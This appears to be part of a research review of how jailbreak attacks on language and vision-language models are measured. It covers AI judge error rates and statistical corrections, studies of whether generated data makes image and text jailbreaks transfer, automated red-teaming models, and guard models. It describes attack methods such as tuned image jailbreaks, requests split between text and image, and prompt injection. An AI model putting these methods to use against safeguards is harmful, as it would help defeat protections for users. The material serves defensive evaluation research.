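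A team can remove the effect of luck by running the kept samples again and reporting only the new answers. It can also require a second success before keeping a sample. In the example, this would leave about 38 prompts, 36 of them strong. Together they would succeed about 57% of the time on a third try. The team would still need that third try to measure the success rate, because the second is now part of the filter.

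How many retries a sample needs depends on the temperature. For one Llama model, Larsen found that a single answer matched the most common label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. However, retries on the same model can't replace tests on held-out models. They show which prompts reliably break that model, but the same prompts may not break others.

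Publishing the unfiltered pool lets other researchers recover the overall rate without testing everything. If *W* is the rejected share of the pool, then

$$\text{pool rate}=(1-W)\times\text{rate on kept samples}+W\times\text{rate on rejected samples}$$

In the example, a fresh test would give a rate of 36.4% on the kept prompts and about 7.5% on the rejected ones. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the pool gives 0.105 × 36.4% + 0.895 × 7.5% = 10.5% for the whole pool. A random sample of the rejected prompts is enough to estimate their rate. Li uses the same weighted average for the difference between two models, so it could also be used to check whether a ranking of models on the kept set holds for the whole pool.

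A public pool of jailbreaks would also help attackers and become outdated quickly. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts for both reasons and keep the evidence for approved auditors and researchers to review. MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark, also has a general safety test, AILuminate, with a public practice set and a private official set. Teams worried about misuse could publish each sample's category and success record without its text.

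Regenerating the set replaces prompts that developers may have trained on. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without any of the original prompts, and the ranking changed for only four of the 45 model pairs. Some or all of those changes may be noise, because the original set did not clearly distinguish the models in 13 of the 45 pairs. But a new set made with the same attacks and selection models will probably have many of the same blind spots, so the pipeline needs new attacks and models as well. Testing a few models on both the old and new sets would show how much of a change in scores comes from the new prompts.

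## Can AI judges be trusted to say which attacks worked?

AI judges make mistakes, and they differ in what they count as a successful attack. The filtering examples so far were simplified by assuming that the judge labels every answer correctly.

### Three standards of success

Suppose an attacker asks for a recipe from the model trained to refuse all help with chocolate cake. A judge could apply any of three standards to the answer.

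| Standard | An answer that just meets it | Judges that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | "Happy to help! Chocolate cake has a long history." | Searches for refusal phrases |
| Apparent compliance | A detailed recipe that leaves out the flour | HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, JADES |
| Correct, usable help | A recipe that works | SEAV and, in part, GuidedEval |

The right standard for a successful attack depends on what the judgment is for. A developer checking whether the model follows its policy should count the flourless recipe as a failure of the model, because the model went along with the request. Someone estimating what an attacker gains should count only the working recipe.

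*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains how the judges in the middle row differ. HarmBench's judge is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognise whether an answer shows a given harmful behaviour. JailbreakBench's judge uses a language model to give a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. In their standard forms, none of them looks up whether the answer is true.

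Many studies use weaker methods to judge whether an attack worked. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most relied on phrase searches or on a language model with no criteria for the particular request. Phrase searches were the most common method and the most error-prone. Of the answers that only reworded the request, a search for refusal phrases counted 88% as successful attacks, and HarmBench's judge counted 64%. Another AI model identified these answers as failures, but a few of the failed answers in the test did contain some harmful information, so the true error rates may be slightly lower.

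### Convincing but wrong answers

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAV, which tests whether the instructions in an answer would work. A language model splits the answer into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. It then works out which steps depend on others and checks that they come in a possible order. It rates the whole answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

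The team tested SEAV and five other methods on 154 answers from an earlier experiment, in which models had deliberately given inaccurate help instead of refusing. A method that judges correctness should reject all 154.

| Judge | Inaccurate answers called successful |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| Single verdict | 57.8% |
| Single verdict with web search | 57.1% |
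| SEAV | 42.2% |

Web search alone barely helped, and SEAV still accepted more than two-fifths of the answers. However, nobody checked that every answer was wrong. Some models may have given correct help by accident, and SEAV would have been right to accept those answers. The result also depends on which language model runs SEAV. With GLM-5 instead of Gemini 3 Flash, the share of answers accepted fell to 18.2%.

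Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to answers that four public datasets label as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51.0%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (34.7%), 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22.1%) and none of 77 from JailbreakQR. No one established whether SEAV or the original labels were right when they disagreed. The samples contain only step-by-step answers and are small, so the margin of error for JailbreakBench is about 14 percentage points either way.

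SEAV counts a dangerous but incorrect answer as a failed attack, even if the model should have refused the request. It can also accept instructions that are too vague to follow, because it mainly checks what an answer contains, not what it leaves out.

SEAV's clearest advantage over StrongREJECT is in checking step-by-step instructions. When Wu and colleagues put the steps of ordinary how-to guides in an impossible order, StrongREJECT changed 1.5% of its positive verdicts, while SEAV changed 61.0%. SEAV also changed 9.6% when the new order was valid. On 262 answers with clear human labels, the two were about equally accurate, at 91.6% for SEAV and 92.0% for StrongREJECT. SEAV costs about 20 cents per answer, so it makes most sense where correctness matters.

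### How often judges agree with people

Mu compared six judges (the four in the table's middle row, JailbreakRadar and JailMeter) on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so the differences between them came from the method. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own classifier. One answer set, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers, including refusals. The other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers and no refusals, and people labelled 73 of those answers as successful jailbreaks.

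JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the cases in JailbreakQR and 95.2% of those in JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar agreed with people noticeably less often.

High accuracy means less when most attacks fail, because a judge that labelled every attack in JailMeter-Eva a failure would be right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. The published figures imply that it marked 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel out in the attack success rate, which the judge would put at 25.8%, close to the true 22.1%. But a team that kept the 85 answers as examples of working jailbreaks would include 30 failed attacks.

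JADES introduced JailbreakQR, and JailMeter introduced JailMeter-Eva, so JADES's lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence of its accuracy than its lead on JailbreakQR. But the ranking isn't settled. When Wu and colleagues ran the judges on Gemini 3 Flash and left out JailbreakQR's partial successes, StrongREJECT was right 92.0% of the time and JADES 81.3%.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can also change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model label the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 with superficial rewording alone. Changing the judge model can have a similar effect. In *MultiBreak* (2026), success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% for the same attacks on two models.

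Huang and colleagues tried to make judges more consistent by writing a checklist for each of 200 requests. Each checklist has an average of 4.3 points, which are things or actions that a useful answer would have to include. The judge, GuidedEval, only has to find which points are present, and the score is the share it finds. The variance between scores from three language models was 76.03% lower than with StrongREJECT's specificity rating alone, and 82% to 83% lower than with the three complete AI judges in the study.

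Part of the improvement comes from the finer scale. If two models disagree about one of four points, their scores differ by 0.25, whereas if they disagree about a yes-or-no verdict, their scores differ by 1. A checklist can also leave out another way of doing the same harm, which would mislead every model that uses it. But the judgments seem close to human ones. On 700 sampled cases, two experts agreed with the main judge model 97.1% and 94.9% of the time, and with each other 93.4% of the time.

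Under GuidedEval, the strongest attack scored only about 30%, although earlier papers had claimed success rates above 90% for some methods. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the requests differ and GuidedEval averages how much of its checklist each answer covers. An average of 30% could mean that every answer covered 30% of its checklist, or that 30% of answers covered all of it and the rest covered none.

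### How small error rates distort the results

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it labels as failures. Suppose both are 90%, and 50 of 1,000 attacks really work.

| | Attacks | Judge reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Really worked | 50 | 45 |
| Really failed | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

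The judge reports a success rate of 14%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%. Only 45 of the 140 reported successes, or 32%, are real. Failed attacks far outnumber successful ones, so mislabeling just 10% of the failures produces more false successes than there are real ones.

If *θ* is the true success rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the expected reported rate *p* is

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

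Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

With this judge, reported rates are too high when the true rate is below 50% and too low when it is above, so safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are. For example, a model that fails on 95% of attacks would appear to fail on 86%.

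If the judge has the same error rates on every model, it still ranks the models correctly, although the gaps in their scores shrink by a fifth. But a model's style can affect how often the judge is wrong. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against model A and 8% against model B, and the judge's specificity is 90% on A's answers but 97% on B's. The judge then reports success rates of about 14% for A and 10% for B, which reverses their order.

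Attacks that try many times benefit most from false positives. If all 20 answers to a request are harmless and the judge has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one as harmful, it will flag at least one of them 88% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that samples many answers had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

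### Tests on image-text cases

Most studies of judge accuracy use text-only attacks. Tests on image-text cases are still scarce, and several from 2025 and 2026 are small checks inside papers on other subjects.

One of the larger tests used plain questions instead of jailbreaks. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, labelled 4,000 answers to questions such as "Should I drink all of this?", paired with a picture of bleach. Only about 4.5% of the answers were unsafe, close to the 5% in the example above. The best of eight judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 68% of the unsafe answers, but only 53% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Both figures were 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it flagged about the right number of answers even though nearly half of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o flagged almost five times as many answers as were unsafe. All three models are from 2024 and have had several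 successors.

The newer GPT-5.2 judge in *MUSE* had a similar weakness. On 140 human-labelled answers, it identified 94% of those that complied with the request, but only 58% of the answers it labelled as compliant really were. The human labels are uncertain too, because on one of *MUSE*'s two measures of success, people agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge.

AI judges do worst on answers to harmless requests about sensitive subjects. For *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) had people label 2,869 answers from 20 multimodal models. When the request was harmful, a majority vote of AI judges missed 18.3% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless ones. When the request was harmless, the vote missed 42.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless ones. People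 found 45 harmful answers among the 1,435 given to harmless requests, while the judges flagged 352. The error rates imply that only about 26 of those 352 were harmful. The 1,435 answers came from just ten requests, so the rates could differ for other topics.

A judge may also need to know what the picture shows. If a model replies "Yes, go ahead" to the question about drinking, the danger isn't clear from the text alone. The judge in *EviSafe* received a written account of the relevant evidence instead of the image, and it agreed with people on 92.5% of 200 decisions. But GPT-5.4 both wrote those accounts and acted as the judge, so if it misread an image, the mistake could affect both the account and the verdict. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a judge of edited images was right 93.0% of the time when it assessed them in context, but 79.9% of the time when it had only the edited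 image.

A model sometimes gives a safe answer because it misunderstood the picture. In *MSTS*, Qwen2-VL answered 7.3% of the questions unsafely, and another 53.0% safely only because it failed to recognise or respond to the danger. An ordinary attack success rate counts these safe answers as successful defences. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) therefore measures image recognition separately from the safety of the answer.

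### Using one judge to filter and to score

Pipelines often use the same judge to select attacks and to report how well they work. In the example with 1,000 attacks, the filter keeps 140 answers, of which 45 are real successes. This set's apparent quality depends on which judge scores it.

| Scorer | Successes among the 140 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge | 140 | 100% |
| Another judge that repeats 80% of the false positives | about 117 | 83% |
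| Another judge with independent errors | 50 | 36% |
| People without errors | 45 | 32% |

Both other judges detect 90% of the real successes. Rechecking the same answers with the same judge can't reveal its mistakes, because it will wrongly accept the same ones again. Generating new answers removes the luck described in the previous section, but doesn't help if the model keeps giving the kind of harmless answer that the judge misclassifies as harmful.

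In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and they considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are clear.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, did only slightly better than chance on average.

This result covers only the answers left after the filter removed the obvious refusals, so judges may do better than chance on the full set. But JailMeter-Eva also leaves out refusals, and the best judges were over 90% accurate on it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks, the models tested and the judges.

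The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. When three of them were all wrong about an answer, the fourth's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Averaging several judges, as VLSafetyBencher does, therefore removes only the errors they don't share. Disagreement still shows that at least one judge is wrong. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) replaced a simple majority vote with a five-level scale because three guard models often gave different verdicts on the same request or response.

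### What human labels can fix

To use the correction formula, a team needs a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The sample has to include answers the judge rejected. If people labelled only the flagged answers, they would find that 32% are real successes, which gives a success rate of 14% × 32% = 4.5%. That is half a point too low because it leaves out the five successes the judge missed.

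Calibration takes many human labels when successes are rare. If people label 200 random answers from the example, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 5.2 points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of other answers. Counting successes in the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of only 3.0 points. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, correcting this judge is more precise than counting successes in the same number of human labels only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%.

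*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also covers PPI++, which combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts and weights the verdicts to reduce the variance. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the margin to about 2.6 points, but it needs human labels for every model tested. The correction formula can reuse one calibration sample across models if the judge's error rates stay the same, but it becomes unstable when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

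Judges' error rates can differ greatly between kinds of requests, so a correction based on one kind can be badly wrong for another. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the judges flagged 24.5% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful, while people found harm in only 3.1%. Correcting the judges' figure with their error rates on harmful requests lowers it only to about 20%. A calibration sample should therefore come from the same kinds of requests, attacks and models as the test.

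The sample used to check a judge also needs enough failures and successes. *Reading Scene States* (2026) compared its judge with people on 50 answers to multimodal attacks and found 92% agreement. The people counted 40 successes and the judge counted 36, so all four disagreements were successes that the judge missed. The judge made no mistakes on the ten failures, but a judge that wrongly marks a quarter of failures as successes would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

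Researchers comparing attacks should check the judge separately on each type of attack. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this with 250 answers from four versions of an image attack. Using human labels instead of the judge's raised one version's success rate by 7.2 points and lowered another's by 3.4, but didn't reverse any of the main comparisons.

A corrected rate doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, so a team that wants a clean set of successful attacks has to check the answers it keeps. In the example, people would have to read 140 answers to find the 45 real successes, and would still miss the five that the judge rejected.

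## Does AI-generated training data make attacks stronger?

Researchers and attackers can also use generated samples to train the attacks themselves. No published study seems to have compared the same attack trained on generated and on human-written data, so it is unknown whether generated data makes attacks stronger. The available evidence suggests that the attack method matters more than the amount of text used to train it.

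### How an attack can learn from generated data

Attackers can use generated text to tune an attack. For the model that refuses to help with chocolate cake, an attacker could have a language model write a long list of cake requests, then adjust the attack until it worked on as many of them as possible.

AI-generated data can also train a small stand-in model that predicts how the target will behave. Each example needs a label recording how the target responded, so the stand-in learns less if the target reveals little. It also reproduces any mistakes the judge makes in labeling. Generated examples can also train a language model to write attacks.

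### The 2024 transfer study

Attackers who can only query a commercial model may prepare an attack on open models and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on models it was not tuned on. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. They tuned images on three sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

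| Text set | Where the text came from | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | An existing set in which every answer follows the same formula | 416 |
| Anthropic red-team data | People's attempts to provoke a model, edited by hand | 416 |
| Generated | Requests by Claude 3 Opus, answers by Llama 3 | 48,000 |

Claude wrote the requests for the generated set but refused to write the answers, so the team used Llama 3 for those. Claude then chose the most harmful of 20 answers to each request and discarded pairs that were not harmful enough. This left 51 pairs on academic cheating, 1,643 on kidnapping, and 1,277 on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is slightly more than the average of about 1,190 per topic. In this case at least, using a generator with safety training did not leave the gravest harms underrepresented.

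The images always jailbroke the model they were tuned on, but they did not transfer to other models in the main tests, whichever text set the team used. An image tuned on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the others.

The choice of text therefore made no difference to transfer, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every attack succeeds on the model it was tuned on and fails on every other model, the results can't show even a large difference in text quality. The sets also differ in style, and the generated one is about 115 times as large as the others. None of them is purely human writing, since even the answers in the Anthropic set presumably began as model outputs. The paper's main charts of failed transfer show only AdvBench.

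Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between very similar models, such as versions of one model that differed only in extra training data. The average harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model the image was tuned on. Tuning the image on eight similar models brought the score on most targets close to the maximum.

Both of these results come from generated text, but the paper attributes the transfer to the similarity of the models, which were much more alike than those in the AdvBench charts. One related model, which had gone through an extra stage of training, resisted even the image tuned on eight similar models with generated text.

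### Later attacks that transferred with little text

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failures without reference to the training text. They argue that models can process the same input similarly overall but represent it differently internally, so an attack on one model's internal representations has little effect on another model unless their representations happen to match closely. They regard an image, in the models they studied, as closer to a change in internal representations than to ordinary text input. The team tuned text jailbreaks on only 25 requests from AdvBench, and these did transfer between the models, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%.

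Image attacks can also transfer with little text. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 50 requests, roughly a thousandth of the number in the 2024 generated set. The attack succeeded on 52% of AdvBench requests on five open models not used in the tuning, up from 6% with no attack.

The team also removed parts of the method while keeping the same requests. On four of the five models, average success fell from 57.6% to between 29.9% and 41.8%, depending on the part removed, so the method clearly mattered. More or better requests might have improved the attack further, but the team did not test different requests with the same method.

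### What *Jailbreak Connectivity* found

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used generated data to train stand-in classifiers, which then guided an image attack. The generated training requests did not overlap with the test requests, so the classifiers could not have memorised the test. They ran the experiments in September and October 2026, with GPT-6 as the judge.

The table compares the attack with two others. FigStep (2023) puts the request into an image as written words. *FORCE* (2025) tries to improve transfer between models by making attacks less dependent on features specific to one model.

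| Target | New attack | Earlier method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 41.94% | 17.25% (FigStep) | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.05% | 19.71% (FigStep) | 27.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.01% | 66.14% (FORCE) | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.56% | 74.62% (FORCE) | 3.9 |

The large leads are over the older method. The lead over FORCE is about four points, and FORCE did better in three of the 13 scenarios on each open model. Repeated runs gave very similar averages, so chance variation in the models' answers probably doesn't explain the gap. The paper has no results for FORCE on the two commercial models, where it might also have come close.

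The rates for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often these models gave harmful help without any attack. Cui and colleagues' attack succeeded 32.26% of the time on three older commercial models, but those models gave harmful help on 20% of requests without it, so the attack added only about 12 percentage points.

In a more extreme example, Schaeffer and colleagues took a prompt that an earlier paper had used to show a successful image jailbreak. They sent it to the same model without the image and got an almost identical answer.

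In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, plain text succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time on the three open models. The missing baseline for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may also be low, but we can't assume so from results on different models.

The test requests came partly from MM-SafetyBench, whose five mild scenarios inflated older results. The new attack's success rate on GPT-5.6 averaged 40.8% in the mild scenarios and 42.7% in the other eight, so the mild scenarios don't explain its success on that model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages were 52.6% and 43.6%, so the mild scenarios raised the overall rate by about 3.5 points.

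### Did the generated data cause the improvement?

Zhang and colleagues removed each of the two kinds of stand-in classifier in turn. This lowered the attack success rate on the two open target models by 15 to 31 points, so the stand-ins helped. Removing another part of the method, which did not depend on the generated data, lowered the rate more, by 42 to 44 points on the same models.

But removing a classifier also removes everything it learned from its training data. The result shows that the attack benefits from a trained stand-in, not that the training data had to come from a language model. The paper doesn't test a stand-in trained on human-written requests, which might have worked just as well or better.

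Methods other than stand-ins can also make an attack transfer. With either classifier removed, the new attack succeeded 39% to 56% of the time on the open targets, well below the 66% and 75% that FORCE achieved with a different approach.

The stand-ins also make the comparison with earlier methods uneven. The paper describes training a separate pair of stand-ins for each target on that target's observed responses, so the targets are not held-out models in the usual sense. FigStep requires no such training. Part of the new attack's lead may therefore come from training on the target's responses, regardless of whether people or an AI wrote the requests that produced them.

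### Models trained to write attacks

The evidence that training helps is clearer for attacking models, but it doesn't show that generated data is better than human-written data. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to attack other models in text. They used 36,220 model-written instructions, each describing a goal and a way to pursue it, and rewarded the attacker when a judge decided its attack had worked.

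| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| New | 20.87% | 29.35% |

A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals, so most of the benefit was limited to the kinds of attack used in training. Scoring may partly explain the contrast, because an AI judge scored the familiar goals, as it had during training, while fixed detection programs scored the new ones.

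Generation also damaged some of the data. The language model that wrote the instructions changed some new goals so much that the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the detector checked for. Attack success on these goals was zero both before and after training, so more data of this kind would not have helped.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacking model of the same name, which was trained on a much larger scale by competing with models that were learning to defend themselves. Most of the reported tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios, but it could try its attacks on the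 target first.

This comparison is between attackers, not sources of training data. GPT-Red learned from the outcomes of its own attempts, and the paper doesn't compare it with a similar model trained on human-written attacks. In early experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies when it trained against only one defender, while training against many defenders encouraged more variety. Adding new defenders may therefore help an attacking model more than adding reworded requests.

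### Why the two image studies can't be compared directly

It would be tempting to conclude that generated data failed in 2024 and worked in 2026. But almost everything else changed as well.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role of generated data | Text for tuning the image | Examples for training stand-ins |
| Models tested | Over 40 open models, from 2024 or earlier | Three newer open models and two commercial ones |
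| Access to the target in transfer tests | None, apart from attacks on similar models | Observed responses |
| Requests each image had to work on | Many | Usually one |
| Judge | Claude 3 Opus, with a five-point scale | GPT-6, with a yes-or-no verdict |

Differences in access and scope both favour the newer attack, because an image made for a single request with guidance about the target faces an easier test than one that has to work on many requests and on an unfamiliar model. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single image on 40 new requests. It succeeded on 34 with the model it was tuned on and on 22 with another model. They tuned this image on 100 existing sentences from AdvBench, so that result did not require newly generated tuning text either.

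Some differences in measured attack strength could also come from the judges. In the 2024 study, Claude 3 Opus judged the answers after helping to write and filter the generated text, so its criteria for harm shaped both the training data and the scores. The team chose it over two specialised classifiers because those often disagreed with the researchers' own judgments.

### A comparison that would settle the question

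A controlled test would change only the training data and keep the attack method, targets, judge and number of queries to each target the same. The human-written and generated sets would need to cover the same topics. Comparing 400 human-written examples with 400 generated ones would show whether the source matters. Comparing 400 generated examples with 40,000 would show whether quantity helps, which is the main advantage of generation.

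For stand-in models, researchers should also train one on randomly shuffled labels. If the attack works just as well with that model, the stand-in trained on the real labels has not learned anything useful about the target.

Research on defences offers a partial precedent. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained Gemma 3 on responses from its predecessor, Gemma 2, as well as on its own, and did the same with two generations of Gemini. Research on attacks could use this design and vary whether a person, an older model or a newer model wrote the examples.

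Detecting a difference like the four-point lead over FORCE would take a fairly large test. If the true success rates were 43% and 47%, a researcher who tested each version on separate requests would need about 2,400 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both versions on the same requests would reduce this to about 1,200 if their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5.

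The comparison would also need several independently produced training sets from each source, and several training runs on each set. Gupta and colleagues repeated one kind of attack five times per model and found that its strength depended heavily on the random starting conditions. With only one run per source, a difference due to chance could be mistaken for a difference in data quality.

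## Can generated attack data make models safer?

Developers use generated attacks to train the model itself to respond safely or to train a separate guard model. The evidence is better for guards, because researchers can test a guard on its own. A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in much more than its safety data, so it is harder to tell whether that data made it safer.

### Training the model itself

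To repair the model that should refuse help with chocolate cake, a developer could collect attacks that got a recipe out of it, write the answer it should have given to each, and fine-tune it on these examples. For an attack *x* and a desired answer *y*, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters *θ* to reduce the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The loss is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. If every desired answer is a refusal, the model can get a low loss by refusing everything, so the data must also include harmless requests with helpful answers.

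The most useful harmless examples differ from the harmful ones in a single respect, like the earlier pairings of cake and bread photos with two requests. A harmless question about tax returns would teach the model much less about the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The examples also need real pictures with the text, since models trained on images and text did better on VLSBench than models trained on text alone.

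GPT-6 Astra is a recent model trained on generated attacks. Besides using the fixed test set described earlier, OpenAI tested it against attackers that change their approach over several turns. These attackers weren't used in Astra's training and were "quite different" from those that were. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, so it had learned to resist more than the style of attack it was trained on. It also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and handled harmful ones more safely. However, Astra differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, so these results don't show how much the generated attacks contributed.

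Safety training can also make a model less creative, less helpful or worse at reasoning. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to train a separate guard model, which leaves the main model unchanged.

### How GuardReasoner-VL was built

GuardReasoner-VL reads a request, with or without an image, and the model's answer. It writes out its reasoning, then labels the request and the answer separately as harmful or harmless.

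The training set has 63,799 texts, 13,267 images and 46,030 text-image pairs. The texts come from four existing safety datasets, the images from five collections that include UnsafeBench and sets of hateful memes, and the pairs from SPA-VL. The new part is the reasoning, which GPT-4o generated. It received the labels for each sample and wrote steps that led to them, about 632,000 in all. If a label was wrong, GPT-4o would have written an argument for the wrong answer.

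Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL to imitate this reasoning. They then ran the fine-tuned model four times on every sample and kept the samples it got wrong all four times. To make harder cases, they joined some of these in pairs, combining their texts and images, and labelled the result harmful if either half was. Joined samples made up a fifth of the 12,000 used in the last stage, reinforcement learning, during which the guard made several attempts at each case and learned from those that scored best. The score depended mainly on whether the guard labelled the request and the answer correctly, and a wrong attempt lost fewer points if its reasoning was longer, up to a limit.

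Keeping only the hardest samples can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 samples have the wrong label, and the guard disagrees with the label four times on 5% of the correctly labelled samples and 90% of the mislabelled ones. The filter then keeps about 49 correctly labelled samples and 27 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 36%. The paper doesn't report how many labels were wrong, but a team using this method should have people check the kept samples.

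The rule for joined samples can also create new errors. "Describe this" with a photo of a chocolate cake and "How do I make this?" with a photo of bread are both harmless. Joined, they could be a request for the cake recipe, yet the rule would label them harmless.

### How well the guard works on unseen data

In the team's own tests, the larger version reached an F1 score of 85.6% on requests from SPA-VL and 70.8% on images without text. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 54.9% and 0.5%. But both test sets come from the same sources as the training data, so these scores don't measure how well the guard handles unfamiliar images.

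The guard's results were uneven on the text tests that came from other sources. It scored 98.3% on HarmBench but only 71.0% on OpenAI's moderation set, where the older, text-only Llama Guard 3 scored 79.7%.

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, retested GuardReasoner-VL on several other multimodal sets. The guard's F1 score was 0.945 on JailBreakV-28K and 0.631 on VLSBench. These sets contain only harmful cases, so there can be no false alarms and precision is always 1. If *R* is the share of harmful cases caught, then

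$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R}\quad\text{and}\quad R=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

The guard caught about 90% of the harmful cases in JailBreakV-28K but only 46% in VLSBench. Text leakage in JailBreakV-28K probably explains much of the difference.

Ant Group's own guard, also called SingGuard, uses far more generated data. Its training set has about 600,000 multimodal samples and 2.5 million texts, some from existing datasets and some generated. For the generated part, a jailbroken model wrote harmful requests and answers, while a safety-trained model wrote matching harmless requests, refusals and safe, helpful answers. The team kept a generated text only if independent relabelling matched its intended label. On VLSBench, the largest SingGuard model caught about 94% of the cases.

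A high catch rate is useful only if the guard doesn't also flag too much harmless material. The *GuardReasoner-VL* paper gives no false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from Ant Group's results on its own test set, SingGuard-Bench. If a set has *U* harmful and *H* harmless cases,

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{U}{H}\times\text{recall}\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)$$

Recall is the share of harmful cases the guard catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The image part has 10,697 harmful and 29,966 harmless images. GuardReasoner-VL had a recall of 0.721 and a precision of 0.691, which gives a false-alarm rate of 11.5%. The table shows the same calculation for three other guards and for image-text pairs.

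| Guard | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged | Harmful pairs caught | Harmless pairs flagged | Split attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 72.1% | 11.5% | 92.5% | 0.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53.0% | 8.3% | 66.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| LLaVAShield | 99.2% | 67.6% | 99.7% | 9.2% | 97.7% |
| SingGuard (8B) | 96.1% | 14.9% | 99.6% | 0.7% | 91.7% |

The attacks in the last column mostly divide a harmful request between text and image. GuardReasoner-VL missed almost two-thirds of them. SingGuard did much better, but it had an advantage because Ant Group built the test with the same risk categories and much the same methods as SingGuard's training data.

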